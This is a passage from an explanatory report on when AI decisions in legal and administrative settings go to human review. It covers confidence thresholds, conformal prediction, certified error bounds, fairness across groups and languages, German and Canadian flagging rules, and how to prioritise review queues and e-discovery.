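Chatrath and colleagues propose publishing this minimum with any claim of reliability, because evaluators often assume the reviewers' success rate instead of measuring it. Even reviewers who approved everything in this example would have a success rate of 60%, because the model had got 120 of the 200 claims right.

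### Conformal prediction

An agency often has to guess what a legal error costs, so it may prefer to promise a maximum error rate. Conformal prediction supports one such promise by replacing a single answer with a set of possible answers, built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any score, even a badly calibrated one.

The usual version, called split conformal prediction, needs past cases that the developers didn't use for training. Suppose an agency has 99 such cases, each a claim that should have been either granted or refused.

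1. For each past claim, the agency takes the probability that the model gave to the correct outcome and subtracts it from 1. A high result means that the correct outcome surprised the model.
2. It sorts the 99 results from lowest to highest and picks the 90th. The general position is $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $n$ is the number of past claims and $\alpha$ is the permitted miss rate, here 10%. Suppose the 90th value is 0.70.
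3. For a new claim, it keeps every outcome whose own result is at most 0.70, meaning every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30.
4. If the model gives refusal 0.85 and grant 0.15, only refusal remains, and the agency may auto-clear the claim. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, both outcomes remain and the claim goes to a reviewer.

The guarantee comes from how the results rank. If the new claim comes from the same mix as the old ones, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among them, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th. In other settings a set can also be empty, which *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets as a sign that the case is too unusual to classify.

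The 90% guarantee applies to all claims together, and a set with both outcomes always contains the right one. Suppose 600 of 1,000 new claims get both outcomes and 400 get one. The method can miss on up to 100 claims, and every miss must be among the 400 with one outcome. If the agency auto-clears those 400, its selective risk could be 25% even though the guarantee holds.

The rate is also an average over possible samples of past claims. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) points out that the number of past cases determines how much the achieved rate varies between samples. The method includes no rule for what reviewers should do with a set that contains two outcomes, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of such a set is "underdefined".

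### A certified ceiling on errors

A court or agency that auto-clears cases needs a limit on selective risk itself. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a procedure that provides one. The agency chooses a ceiling for this risk, such as 5%, and a confidence level, such as 95%. It then applies a candidate threshold to past cases with known outcomes and counts the cases that would be auto-cleared ($n$) and the errors among them ($k$).

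The observed error rate, $k/n$, could be low by luck. The Clopper–Pearson bound allows for this by finding the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the count:

$$r^{+} = \max\{\, r : \Pr(\text{at most } k \text{ errors in } n \text{ cases} \mid r) \ge \delta \,\}$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted chance of being wrong about the ceiling, which is 0.05 at 95% confidence. If the agency finds no errors, the formula reduces to $r^{+} = 1 - \delta^{1/n}$. The agency may use the threshold only if the bound is at or below the ceiling.

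| Auto-cleared past cases | Errors found | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0% | 11.3% |
| 59 | 0 | 0% | 4.95% |
| 93 | 1 | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% |

So 25 cases without a single error still can't support a 5% ceiling. The agency would need 59.

Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one makes it more likely that the chosen threshold passed by luck. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of thresholds corrects for this but requires much more data. Another remedy is to test the thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the strictest, and stop at the first failure. If no threshold passes, the model and its score can't support the promise. In Dong and Shinnou's tests on common-sense questions, the model Vicuna-7B never qualified for a 5% ceiling in 100 attempts.

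*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) measured how much this caution matters. Models judged which of two summaries people would prefer, and the target was 90% agreement with people on the cases the models decided. Setting GPT-4's threshold at 0.90, as if its confidence were calibrated, met the target in only 42% of 1,000 runs. Choosing the lowest threshold that reached 90% on past data, with no allowance for chance, met it in 47.5%. A certified procedure using three models met it in 90.8%, in line with its 90% guarantee, but decided only 55.7% of the cases, compared with 89.6% for the simple threshold.

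All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble past ones. An amended statute, a new application form or an unannounced update to the model can break that assumption, and the certificate does not show when this has happened.

### A thousand human rights cases

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, August 2026) is the most detailed test of these ideas on legal material. It used 1,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The task was to predict, from the paragraphs describing the facts, whether the Court had found at least one violation.

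Each system had a "reader", which scored how strongly each paragraph pointed to a violation, and a formula for combining the scores. Two of the readers were the language models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The third was a simple statistical model that counted words and short phrases and had learned from 9,000 earlier cases which ones accompany violations. Saka wanted to know whether the elaborate methods of combining evidence that some legal technology products promote work better than simply asking a language model.

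They didn't. The language models read a balanced sample of 200 cases, half of them with violations. Ranking quality, measured by AUROC, was close to 0.83 for most systems:

| System | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's own estimate for the case | 0.830 | 0.851 |
| Language model with evidence fusion | 0.816 | 0.783 |
| Word counts with evidence fusion (no language model) | 0.831 | 0.831 |

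Fusion also worsened calibration, raising expected calibration error from 0.158 to 0.457 for Opus and from 0.205 to 0.463 for GPT-5.5. Taking a plain average of the paragraph scores did not worsen calibration.

In one such case, national courts had rejected a man's paternity claim as out of time without considering his reasons for the delay or the child's interests, and the European Court found a violation. Opus scored the nine paragraphs between 0.56 and 0.97 and put the probability of a violation at 0.70. The Bayesian odds fusion formula reduced that to 0.12. It started from the share of training cases with violations, 89.8%, and treated any paragraph scoring below that as evidence against a violation. A paragraph scored at 0.70 therefore cut the odds of a violation by almost three-quarters. Saka removed another formula, Dempster–Shafer, because it was wrong in about three-quarters of the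 cases where it gave a definite answer.

Saka argues that fusion still helps decide which cases need human review. With fusion, the share of wrong outputs sent to review rose from about 68% to 87%. But the system did this by sending far more cases to review, auto-clearing only about 21% of cases instead of 51–59%. Dividing the escaped errors by the auto-cleared cases gives a selective risk of roughly 20–22% with fusion and 12–14% without it, so by this measure fusion made the auto-cleared decisions worse.

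The main result comes from a later, tuned system, which recalibrated the scores, used separate thresholds for "violation" and "no violation", and applied a Clopper–Pearson bound. Saka repeatedly split the 1,000 cases in half at random, set the thresholds on one half and tested them on the other. With a target of 95% accuracy, the system decided 14% of cases without human review and got 96.8% of those right. The cases it sent to review contained 96.3% of its errors.

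Opus and GPT-5.5 scored only 200 of the cases, so the 1,000-case run must have used the word-count reader. The result therefore does not show how well a modern language model can select cases for review.

"Caught" means only that the system sent the case to a person, and nobody reviewed the cases in the study. Because the system sent 86% of all cases to review, choosing the same number at random would have caught about 86% of the errors. The untuned system that Saka used for comparison was barely better than random, sending 71% of cases to review and catching 72% of the errors.

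The Court had found a violation in 89.8% of the cases, so a system that always answered "violation" would be right 89.8% of the time without reading anything. Per 1,000 cases, and supposing that reviewers miss 40% of the errors they receive and spoil no right outputs, the results would be roughly as follows:

| | Tuned system | Untuned system | Always "violation", no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-cleared cases | 140 | 291 | 1,000 |
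| Escaped errors | 5 | 40 | 102 |
| Cases sent to a reviewer | 860 | 709 | 0 |
| Routed errors | 120 | 100 | 0 |
| Final wrong decisions | 53 | 80 | 102 |

The 40% miss rate is illustrative, and measured rates appear in the section on reviewers who check AI findings and drafts. At that rate, reviewers would miss nearly 50 of the 120 errors that the tuned system sends them, almost ten times as many as the errors it doesn't send for review. They would also have to read about 740 cases that the system had already got right. Tuning reduced selective risk from about 14% to 3%, but most of the remaining errors would be ones that reviewers miss, and the study didn't test reviewers.

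The certified ceiling held for "violation", failing in only 1.5% of the random splits. For "no violation", the outcome in which the applicant loses, it failed in 46% of them. Half of the dataset contains only about 51 such cases. Even if a system auto-cleared all 51 without error, the exact upper bound on its error rate would be 5.7%, so a strict procedure would usually not have certified a 5% ceiling for this outcome and would have sent those cases to a person. Saka acknowledges the failure and recommends more data or a less demanding target.

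The test was also easier than real use would be. Both halves of the data came from the same set of judgments, so the test didn't examine whether a threshold set on one year's cases works on the next year's. The facts also came from the judgments, and Santosh and colleagues note that courts often don't finalise their statement of the facts until they know the outcome. A system handling live cases would have only the parties' versions of the facts.

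Saka works for JudicialMind, a legal AI vendor, and concludes that vendors can more easily defend a claim of reliable selective automation than a claim of better prediction. The negative findings about fusion are more convincing than the positive finding because they count against products like JudicialMind's. The positive finding needs to be replicated with language models as readers, later cases and real reviewers.

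### Releasing privileged documents by mistake

In a US lawsuit, each side may have to hand over huge numbers of documents, and releasing a privileged one by mistake can forfeit its protection. In *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery*, Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026) simulated this work in June with 5,000 invented documents that two attorneys had labelled.

An agent built on GPT-4o classified each document ten times. The more its answers varied, the higher the document's uncertainty score, and documents that scored above a chosen threshold went to an attorney.

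| Sent to an attorney | Privileged documents wrongly released |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3% |
| 12.4% | 5.1% |
| 23.7% | 3.2% |
| 47.9% | 1.7% |
| 100% | 0.4% |

The first reviews prevented the most mistakes. Sending 12.4% of documents to an attorney cut the release rate by 3.2 percentage points, while increasing the share from 47.9% to 100% cut it by only 1.3 points. The choice of documents also seems to have mattered. If attorneys had reviewed a random 23.7% of documents, as successfully as they did in full review, the rate would have fallen only to about 6.4%.

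Sinha and colleagues estimate that the 23.7% setting would save 76% of attorneys' hours at a level of risk they call "comparable". But 3.2% is eight times the rate under full review, and the estimate assumes, without timing any attorneys, that the uncertain documents take no longer to read than the others. The system also had other safeguards, which they didn't test separately, so the results may not be due to the uncertainty threshold alone.

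The fully automated system had a recall of 0.74. If that means it found 74% of the privileged documents, it missed 26% of them, which is hard to reconcile with the 8.3% figure. The simulation is useful for illustrating diminishing returns, but not for forecasting a law firm's release rates.

### Unequal results for different groups

A threshold can raise average accuracy and still widen the gap between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) covers five datasets of images and text. In one, the model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. When it answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-performing group, but from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. In a dataset of photographs, answering fewer questions lowered accuracy for the worst group.

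The reason is that a model may learn a shortcut that works for most people but fails for a particular group. It will still apply the shortcut to that group with high confidence, so its errors will clear the threshold. Jones and colleagues found that the problem largely disappeared when they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before applying any threshold. That training requires data on who belongs to which group, which an agency may not have.

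Groups can also differ in how often their cases clear the threshold. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three decision models on 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, with a threshold of 0.9. With OpenAI's model, 59% of the English requests cleared the threshold, compared with 36% of the Swahili ones and 27% of the Javanese ones. Lower accuracy explains only part of this gap. Among requests that the three models answered correctly in both English and the other language, the English version cleared the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average.

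These requests were trivial compared with a benefit claim, but the same pattern in an agency would make applicants who write in Swahili wait longer, even when the model had understood them. An ordinary calibration check might not reveal this pattern. For OpenAI's model, Yao and colleagues detected no difference in calibration error between English and any other language.

When each language had its own threshold, set to allow 5% errors, coverage for English was still 17 to 19 points higher than the average for the other languages. Certifying the separate thresholds also took a lot of data. With 300 labelled requests per language, it succeeded in 63% of attempts for one model, 55% for another and 11% for the third. Machine translation into English worked better, cutting the gap on correctly answered requests to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. With legal documents, though, an agency would have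 to check that the translation hadn't changed the meaning.

Unequal coverage could also be unlawful. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) analyses uncertainty thresholds under the UK's Equality Act 2010, using consumer credit and reoffending predictions as examples. It examines a design in which officials see the model's prediction only when it is fairly certain and otherwise decide unaided. Women and racial minorities may be under-represented in the training data for reoffending models, which would make predictions about them less certain. Officials would then more often decide their cases unaided, which is slower and less consistent.

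The Act prohibits a neutral rule that puts people with a protected characteristic, such as sex or race, at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that a threshold could fall under this ban on indirect discrimination. To justify the threshold, an agency would have to show that having officials decide uncertain cases without the model's help reduces errors, and that no less harmful option would work. They prefer showing officials every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones, although they accept that officials might misread the warnings. Their argument rests on hypothetical systems rather than a court ruling on such a threshold.

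They also list recalibration and separate thresholds for each group as alternatives. Separate thresholds carry their own legal risk, because treating someone less favourably on the ground of sex or race is direct discrimination, which the Act almost never allows an agency to justify. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes another method, which also withholds predictions that fit a known pattern of discrimination, however confident the model is. On Wisconsin reoffending data, this method narrowed the differences in error rates between demographic groups.

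## Flagging rules: cases that go to a person whatever the score

A threshold can't catch mistakes a model makes with high confidence. Training on more relevant material doesn't always reduce overconfidence. When Santosh and colleagues compared three legal language models of the same size, those trained on more of the European Court of Human Rights' own texts were more overconfident on that court's cases, possibly because they had learned misleading patterns from them.

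Flagging rules apply whatever the score, so they can catch some of these high-confidence mistakes. They also cover decisions that the law doesn't let a model make alone, even if it would get them right. The table below sorts invented example rules by what triggers them. "Open-textured" law uses words that leave room for judgment, such as "reasonable".

| Trigger | Example of a rule | What it can catch | What it misses |
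|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion or open-textured law | An official decides whenever the statute asks what is "reasonable" | A judgment call that the model treats as settled | Mistakes in applying fixed rules |
| High stakes | An official reads any case that could cost someone their home | The most harmful errors | Small sums that matter a lot to a poor applicant |
| A refusal | An official reads every proposed refusal | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals, and approvals for too little money |
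| Missing or conflicting evidence | Two documents give different dates | Conclusions that rest on a gap in the file | Evidence that is consistent but false |
| A new kind of case | The statute changed within the past year | Answers based on the old law | New problems that look ordinary |
| A vulnerable party | The applicant is a child or has a serious mental illness | Errors that the person is unlikely to contest | Vulnerability that the file doesn't mention |
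| A party's objection | The applicant asks for a person to decide | Facts that only the applicant knows | Errors that nobody notices |

Sending every eviction to a person is simpler and probably safer than relying on the threshold alone, though an agency could in principle do the latter. If a review costs $60 and a wrong eviction costs $60,000, the cost formula for thresholds gives 0.999. To certify an error rate of 0.1% or lower at 95% confidence, the agency would need about 3,000 past cases without a single mistake.

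Rules that flag new kinds of case are useful because confidence scores may be least reliable for them. The largest model that Santosh and colleagues tested was worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones on Convention articles that the Court rarely finds violated than on those it often finds violated. New cases are hard to recognise, though, because a claim can use familiar words and still depend on a point that no court has decided.

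### Germany: discretion and tax returns

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an agency issue a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. An agency has discretion when it can choose what to do once a case meets the legal conditions, and a margin of judgment when it has some freedom in deciding whether a case meets a vague condition. According to Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, regional public broadcasters may fully automate their licence-fee notices, but only where there is no discretion or margin of judgment.

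An agency can apply this rule by reading the statute once for each type of decision, without looking at individual files. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's *Germany* (2026) describes one interpretation, that legislators wanted to limit full automation to decisions that computers can handle easily and courts can fully review.

Section 35a doesn't address errors in applying fixed conditions, and it doesn't stop a model from drafting a discretionary decision for an official to sign. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that German agencies have barely used full automation, while decision-support tools have spread to many fields and face few legal barriers. They warn that officials may stop exercising their discretion and accept the software's recommendations uncritically. Section 35a guarantees that an official takes part, but not that the official forms an independent view.

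Tax is better suited to automation because so much of it is routine. Section 155(4) of Germany's Fiscal Code allows fully automated tax assessments unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Section 88(5) lets the tax authorities use risk management systems to find the cases that need a closer look, and sets four minimum requirements:

- The system must select enough cases at random for officials to review comprehensively.
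- Officials must review the cases that the system flags.
- Officials must be able to pick other cases themselves.
- The authorities must regularly check whether the system is achieving its goals.

Letting officials pick cases covers problems for which nobody has written a rule, such as a local tax dodge that an experienced official recognises.

These provisions took effect in January 2017, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, and the authorities keep the technical details secret. The Code forbids publishing them if doing so could jeopardise consistent and lawful taxation, so outsiders can't test how well the flags work. Germany republished the Code in January 2025 and last amended it in February 2026, according to Omnilex's *Abgabenordnung (AO)* (1976).

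State auditors can inspect the system. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by Rhineland-Palatinate's audit office (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz), describes flags for items that a taxpayer declares for the first time and for figures that differ sharply from the previous year's. Officials were generally supposed to check only the flagged items, so a reviewer can miss an error elsewhere in the return. For example, if the software flags a new rental property, the official may approve the return without noticing an exaggerated claim for commuting costs. The flags are also meant to catch lost tax revenue, so they presumably do little for a taxpayer who forgets a deduction.

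Flags also need accurate data. In almost 40% of the cases that the auditors examined, tax offices hadn't recorded the taxpayer's figures correctly, which undermines comparisons with earlier years. Officials must review randomly selected returns comprehensively, but they gave these no closer attention than the flagged ones. The auditors found shortcomings in 293 of 488 such assessments (60%), counting both missed checks and wrong results. The state tax office replied that officials had handled most of them before receiving new training, and pointed to signs of improvement.

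### Canada: automatic approvals, human refusals

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, treats approvals and refusals differently. When people apply for visitor visas from abroad, software picks out the routine applications and automatically finds those applicants eligible. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives the example of certain applicants whom Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years. After the software finds an applicant eligible, an officer assesses whether the person is admissible, checking criminal records, for example, and makes the final decision, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*.

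The system sorts the remaining applications by complexity and assigns them to officers, who assess eligibility themselves. When IRCC (2022) extended the system to all visitor visa applications from abroad, it announced that only an officer can refuse an application and that the system never recommends a refusal.

An officer must always decide on the visa, but routine applicants can be found eligible without one. Canada has gone further with electronic travel authorizations and a temporary emergency travel scheme for Ukrainians. Software makes the final decision to approve some of those applications, using only rules that officers wrote.

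Automating only approvals prevents the software from wrongly refusing anyone by itself. But a wrong finding of eligibility may go uncorrected unless the officer reopens the question. The design may also disadvantage the remaining applicants, because an officer who knows that the software approves the easy cases may view the others with more suspicion. And if a past approval helps an application count as routine, someone whom Canada wrongly refused before also loses that advantage.

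The published assessments don't show how often any of this happens. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023) lists the system at impact level 2 on a government scale of 1 to 4. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* comes with a 2018 peer review by the National Research Council. That review was finished a year before the government's directive on automated decisions took effect, and it doesn't cover everything in the directive. The Open Government Portal shows that IRCC last modified the assessment's record in January 2025. IRCC doesn't appear to have published figures on how many automatic findings were wrong, or on whether officers now refuse the remaining applicants more often.

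### Does complexity predict error?

An agency could also flag complex cases, because models may get them wrong more often. One measure of complexity is the number of issues. If a model decides each issue correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all five issues in a claim right about 77% of the time. In practice errors are often related, which would make the drop smaller.

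The length of the legal text is another measure. In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) had GPT-5.1 turn Dutch environmental law into sets of rules that software can run, for example to tell someone whether a wind turbine requires notice to the authorities. Graus then scored, from 0 to 1, how similar the results were in structure to 95 models that experts had built for a government website. Some of the expert models determine which legal requirements apply to an activity, and others check whether an application is complete.

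| Feature of the legal text | Which requirements apply | Is the application complete |
|---|---|---|
| Short sentences (10–14 words on average) | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Long sentences (17–24 words) | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Few cross-references (0–4) | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Many cross-references (9 or more) | 0.37 | 0.54 |

Longer sentences went with worse results for both kinds of model, but cross-references mattered for only one of them, and the number of listed items showed no consistent pattern. Structural similarity is also an imperfect stand-in for correctness, since 36% of the generated models that closely resembled the experts' versions gave the same answers as those versions in fewer than half of the tests. So an agency shouldn't assume that long or heavily cross-referenced provisions cause wrong decisions until it has checked its own past cases.

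Disagreement among judges is a more direct sign of a hard case. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2024) collected the judges' votes in about 11,000 cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The judges split on about 7% of the alleged violations, and a single judge dissented in roughly 60% of the split decisions by seven-judge chambers.

Xu and colleagues then used LegalBERT, a small language model, to predict which violations the Court had found. Its F1 score, which combines the share of those violations it predicted with the share of its predictions that were right, was 69.3 out of 100 on unanimous decisions and 53.7 on split ones. Its expected calibration error was also worse on split decisions, at 30% compared with 23%. But the model did not do measurably worse on close votes than on lone dissents. LegalBERT is far weaker than current models, whose errors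 may follow a different pattern.

A split vote can't serve as a flag anyway, because judges vote at the end of a case. An agency would need a sign that is visible when the case arrives, and Xu and colleagues tested several candidates:

| Feature of the case | Disagreement among judges |
|---|---|
| State with a high democracy ranking | Slightly higher |
| Vulnerable applicant | Higher |
| Hearing before the 17-judge Grand Chamber | No clear difference |
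| "Key case" chosen by the Court for its importance | Slightly lower |

The result for vulnerable applicants would support a flag, but it is weak. It covers only cases under Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman treatment. The paper also reports a p-value of 0.006, but its test statistic of −1.89 normally corresponds to about 0.06, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result for key cases suggests that a case's importance is a poor guide to how contested it is, although the Court chooses its key cases only after deciding them.

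A flag that caught every split decision would probably still miss most of the model's errors, because 1,463 of the 1,575 decisions in the test were unanimous and the model made many mistakes on those too.

### Flags by type of error

A flag can also apply to one part of an output, so that a lawyer checks the riskiest clauses in a contract summary first. In *LegalHalluLens* (June 2026), Yadav and Gurugubelli had four models extract 41 types of clause from 510 commercial contracts. When a model correctly detected a clause, they checked whether it had reported the content accurately.

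| Content of the clause | Number of clause types | Content errors across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, such as a cap on liability | 5 | 67–74% |
| Obligations and rights | 27 | 65–74% |
| Facts, such as the governing law | 3 | 36–47% |
| Dates and periods | 6 | 29–35% |

The models' overall error rates, all between 51% and 57%, hide these differences. Yadav and Gurugubelli recommend that people review all flagged clauses about obligations and numbers. Those priorities are reasonable, but they wouldn't reduce the work much, because the two groups make up 32 of the 41 clause types. Leaving the dates unread would also be hard to defend when about three in ten are wrong.

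Models with the same overall error rate can make opposite kinds of mistake. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32b were both wrong about 52% of the time, but GPT-5.2 tended to add conditions that weren't in the contract, while Qwen tended to leave out conditions that were. To measure this, Yadav and Gurugubelli defined a risk direction index:

$$\text{RDI} = \frac{p_{\text{extra}} - p_{\text{missing}}}{100}$$

Here $p_{\text{extra}}$ is the percentage of a model's content errors that added a condition, and $p_{\text{missing}}$ is the percentage that dropped one. GPT-5.2 scored +0.161 and Qwen −0.202. A reviewer can see an added condition in the summary, look for it in the contract and reject it. A dropped condition is missing from the summary, so the reviewer of a model like Qwen has to start from the contract.

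A clause that the model never finds is even harder to flag. Llama 3.3 missed 52.8% of the numerical clauses in the contracts, and a rule that checks every extracted number would not have flagged any of them. A law firm would also need a rule that sends a contract to a lawyer when an expected clause, such as a liability cap, seems to be missing.

Adding more AI agents reduced only some of these errors. Yadav and Gurugubelli tested this on 120 contracts by having several agents, all built on one small model, debate the model's findings. Invented clauses fell from 524 to 287, but real clauses with wrong content fell only from 642 to 641.

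The error rates may be too high. A single AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked all the answers by strict criteria, and no lawyer checked its marks. It classed 62–71% of the content errors as errors of scope, some of which may only be quotations that were slightly too long or too short. The ranking of clause types by error rate is more convincing than the exact rates, because numbers and obligations had the highest error rates for all four models.

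### Review only on appeal

All the rules so far apply before a decision takes effect. *How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes that the model make every initial decision and that human experts hear only the appeals, much as higher courts review lower ones. Cohen and colleagues argue that this keeps most of the efficiency of automation, because people review only a limited number of cases. In those cases, people can add moral and legal reasoning and consider information the model never had. Most of the paper's examples come from medicine, such as the allocation of donor organs.

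The proposal makes good use of what the affected person knows. If the agency has mixed up two people with the same name, the applicant can see the error at once, but a model working from the mixed-up file might still give its decision a very high confidence score.

The main objection to relying on appeals is that many people never contest a decision. In US debt-collection lawsuits, for example, many defendants don't respond, and the creditor usually wins by default. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 100 applicants, 10 of them appeal, and reviewers correct 8 of those decisions, leaving 92 wrong refusals in place. If officials had instead read every refusal before it was issued and corrected only half of the wrong ones, 50 would remain.

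People who are ill, poor or unable to read the letter are probably less likely to appeal, though a wrong refusal may hurt them most. Nobody appeals against a mistake in their own favour. The comparison with courts is also imperfect, because a higher court reviews a decision that a judge has already considered, whereas here no person would have looked at the case before the appeal. Appeals are a valuable addition to advance review, but they seem a poor replacement for it in benefit refusals.

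### One claim and five rules

An applicant with severe depression and no lawyer claims a disability benefit. Her doctor's letter says that she has been unable to work since 1 March, but her employer paid her in April. The model concludes that she was still working and proposes a refusal, with a confidence score of 0.97. The agency's threshold is 0.95, so without flagging rules the refusal would take effect unread. The agency has five rules:

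| Rule | Triggered? | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| The law leaves the agency a choice | No, the statute sets fixed conditions | |
| The proposed outcome is a refusal | Yes | The applicant would get nothing |
| The evidence conflicts | Yes | The letter and the April pay record don't fit together |
| The case is of a new kind | No, the agency has decided many like it | |
| The applicant is vulnerable | Yes | She may not contest a wrong refusal |

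The reviewer opens the pay record, sees that the April payment was for unused holiday, and overrides the refusal. The refusal rule alone would have sent the file to the reviewer, but with a confident draft and no hint of what might be wrong with it. The reviewer knew where to look because the file was also flagged for conflicting evidence.

Small changes to the case would stop some of the rules from flagging it. If the model had proposed granting the benefit from 1 May instead of 1 March, the refusal rule wouldn't have applied, even though the applicant would have lost two months of payments. A better rule would flag any outcome that gives applicants less than they asked for. If the doctor's letter had given no date, the software might not have detected a conflict.

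The rules also limit how much the agency can automate. Suppose the model proposes refusing 300 of 1,000 claims. The rule on conflicting evidence adds 40 more claims to the refusals, and the rule on vulnerable applicants adds another 30. Reviewers then have at least 370 files to read, so the agency can automate at most 63% of the decisions, however high the confidence scores are. Dropping the rule on vulnerable applicants would save only 30 reviews, because the other rules already flag the rest of the claims it covers.

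## Review priority: which cases are read first, and how the rest are sampled

The agency in the last example has at least 370 files for its officials to read. At 20 minutes a file, that takes about 123 hours. If the officials have only 80 hours this week, they will read 240 files and leave at least 130 waiting. The order in which they read the files therefore determines which mistakes they reach in time.

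### What a review is worth

One way to set the order is to estimate how much harm each minute of reading prevents:

$$V = \frac{p_e \times h \times c}{t}$$

Here $p_e$ is the chance that the model's output is wrong, $h$ is the harm if the wrong decision takes effect, $c$ is the chance that a reviewer who reads the case corrects the error, and $t$ is the reading time in minutes. If the confidence scores are well calibrated, $p_e$ is 1 minus the score. Suppose three cases are waiting and reviewers correct half of the errors in each kind:

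| Case | Chance of error | Harm | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 10 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.10 | 20 | 20 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.25 | 4 | 5 | 0.10 |

An official who starts with the lowest confidence reads A, then C, then B. Ranking by value per minute gives C, B, A. With 25 minutes, the official could read C and B and prevent an expected 1.5 units of harm. Reading A and C instead would prevent only 0.7 units and leave too little time for B.

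The correction rate matters as much as the other terms. If officials corrected only 10% of the errors in cases like C, C's value would fall to 0.02 and B would be read first. The correction rate is probably the term an agency knows least well, because measuring it requires a record of the errors that reviewers missed.

The ranking can also be slightly wrong when time is short. An official with 20 minutes who starts with C can't finish B, although reading B alone would have prevented the most harm. This hardly matters in a queue of hundreds. More seriously, case A may never be read if higher-ranked cases keep arriving. The agency can prevent this by raising a case's priority as it ages or by setting a maximum wait.

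The formula also treats each case separately, which is wrong when applicants compete for places. Chicago Booth's *The Best Experts May Be People-Assisted Machines* describes research by Zhiqiang Zhang, Pengyi Shi and Amy Ward on Adult Redeploy Illinois, a programme that offers some offenders an alternative to prison. They ranked candidates by weighing the savings from avoiding prison against the costs of the programme and of possible reoffending. Nobody knew a candidate's true risk, so a model estimated the probability of each risk level and averaged the results.

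In a simulation where people reviewed some of the model's decisions, review helped most when the model had low confidence about whether to admit or refuse someone. This supports reading low-confidence cases first when the potential harm and the reading time are similar.

The simulated reviewers never made a mistake, which makes human review look better than it would be in practice. Even without reviewer mistakes, a correct override could lead to a new error. If a reviewer rejects someone whom the model wrongly admitted, the free place goes to the next person in line, whose ranking may also be wrong. Reviewing that person's file before offering the place would be a sensible precaution.

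### Technology-assisted document review

US lawyers have used ranked queues for more than a decade to find the documents that the other side in a lawsuit has requested. Lawyers call such documents "responsive", and there may be thousands of them among millions of others. In technology-assisted review, software learns from reviewers' decisions and chooses what they read next. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from an association of e-discovery specialists, explains the usual version, continuous active learning:

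1. Reviewers mark some documents as responsive or not.
2. A model learns from these marks and scores every unread document by how likely it is to be responsive.
3. The software puts the highest-scoring documents at the front of the queue, and reviewers mark those.
4. The model retrains on the new marks and scores the remaining documents again. This can happen after every decision or in batches.
5. Reviewers stop when responsive documents become rare, and the lawyers then check the result by sampling.

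The best review order depends partly on what happens to the files that nobody reads. In legal document review, lawyers won't hand over a document that nobody has read, so if a document has a 90% chance of being responsive, leaving it unread has a 90% chance of being a mistake. Reading the documents most likely to be responsive first is therefore consistent with the priority formula. But in a benefits agency that automatically clears unread claims, the chance of a mistake is highest where the model's confidence is lowest.

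Lawyers can also start with the most uncertain documents, those with scores near 50%. Marking one of these usually improves the model more than marking another obvious match, so the model may become accurate sooner, but reviewers find the most important documents later. This order makes more sense if the software will classify the remaining documents. If people will read everything before handing it over, starting with the documents most likely to be relevant is usually better.

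Deciding when to stop reviewing is partly a legal judgment, because US courts expect the effort to be proportionate to the case. Suppose 600 of the first 1,000 documents were responsive, but only 10 of the latest 1,000. Reviewers are now reading 100 documents to find one responsive document, which may be worthwhile in a billion-dollar case but not in a small contract dispute. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, describe this as watching the slope of the gain curve, which plots responsive documents found against documents read.

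### Language models as document reviewers

A large language model can classify every document from written instructions, leaving people to check only samples. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn's lawyers disclosed in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* that they were using an AI tool, Relativity's aiR, this way. The tool made the final decisions on responsiveness, and people reviewed samples from each category. Neither the plaintiffs nor the court questioned whether this was allowed.

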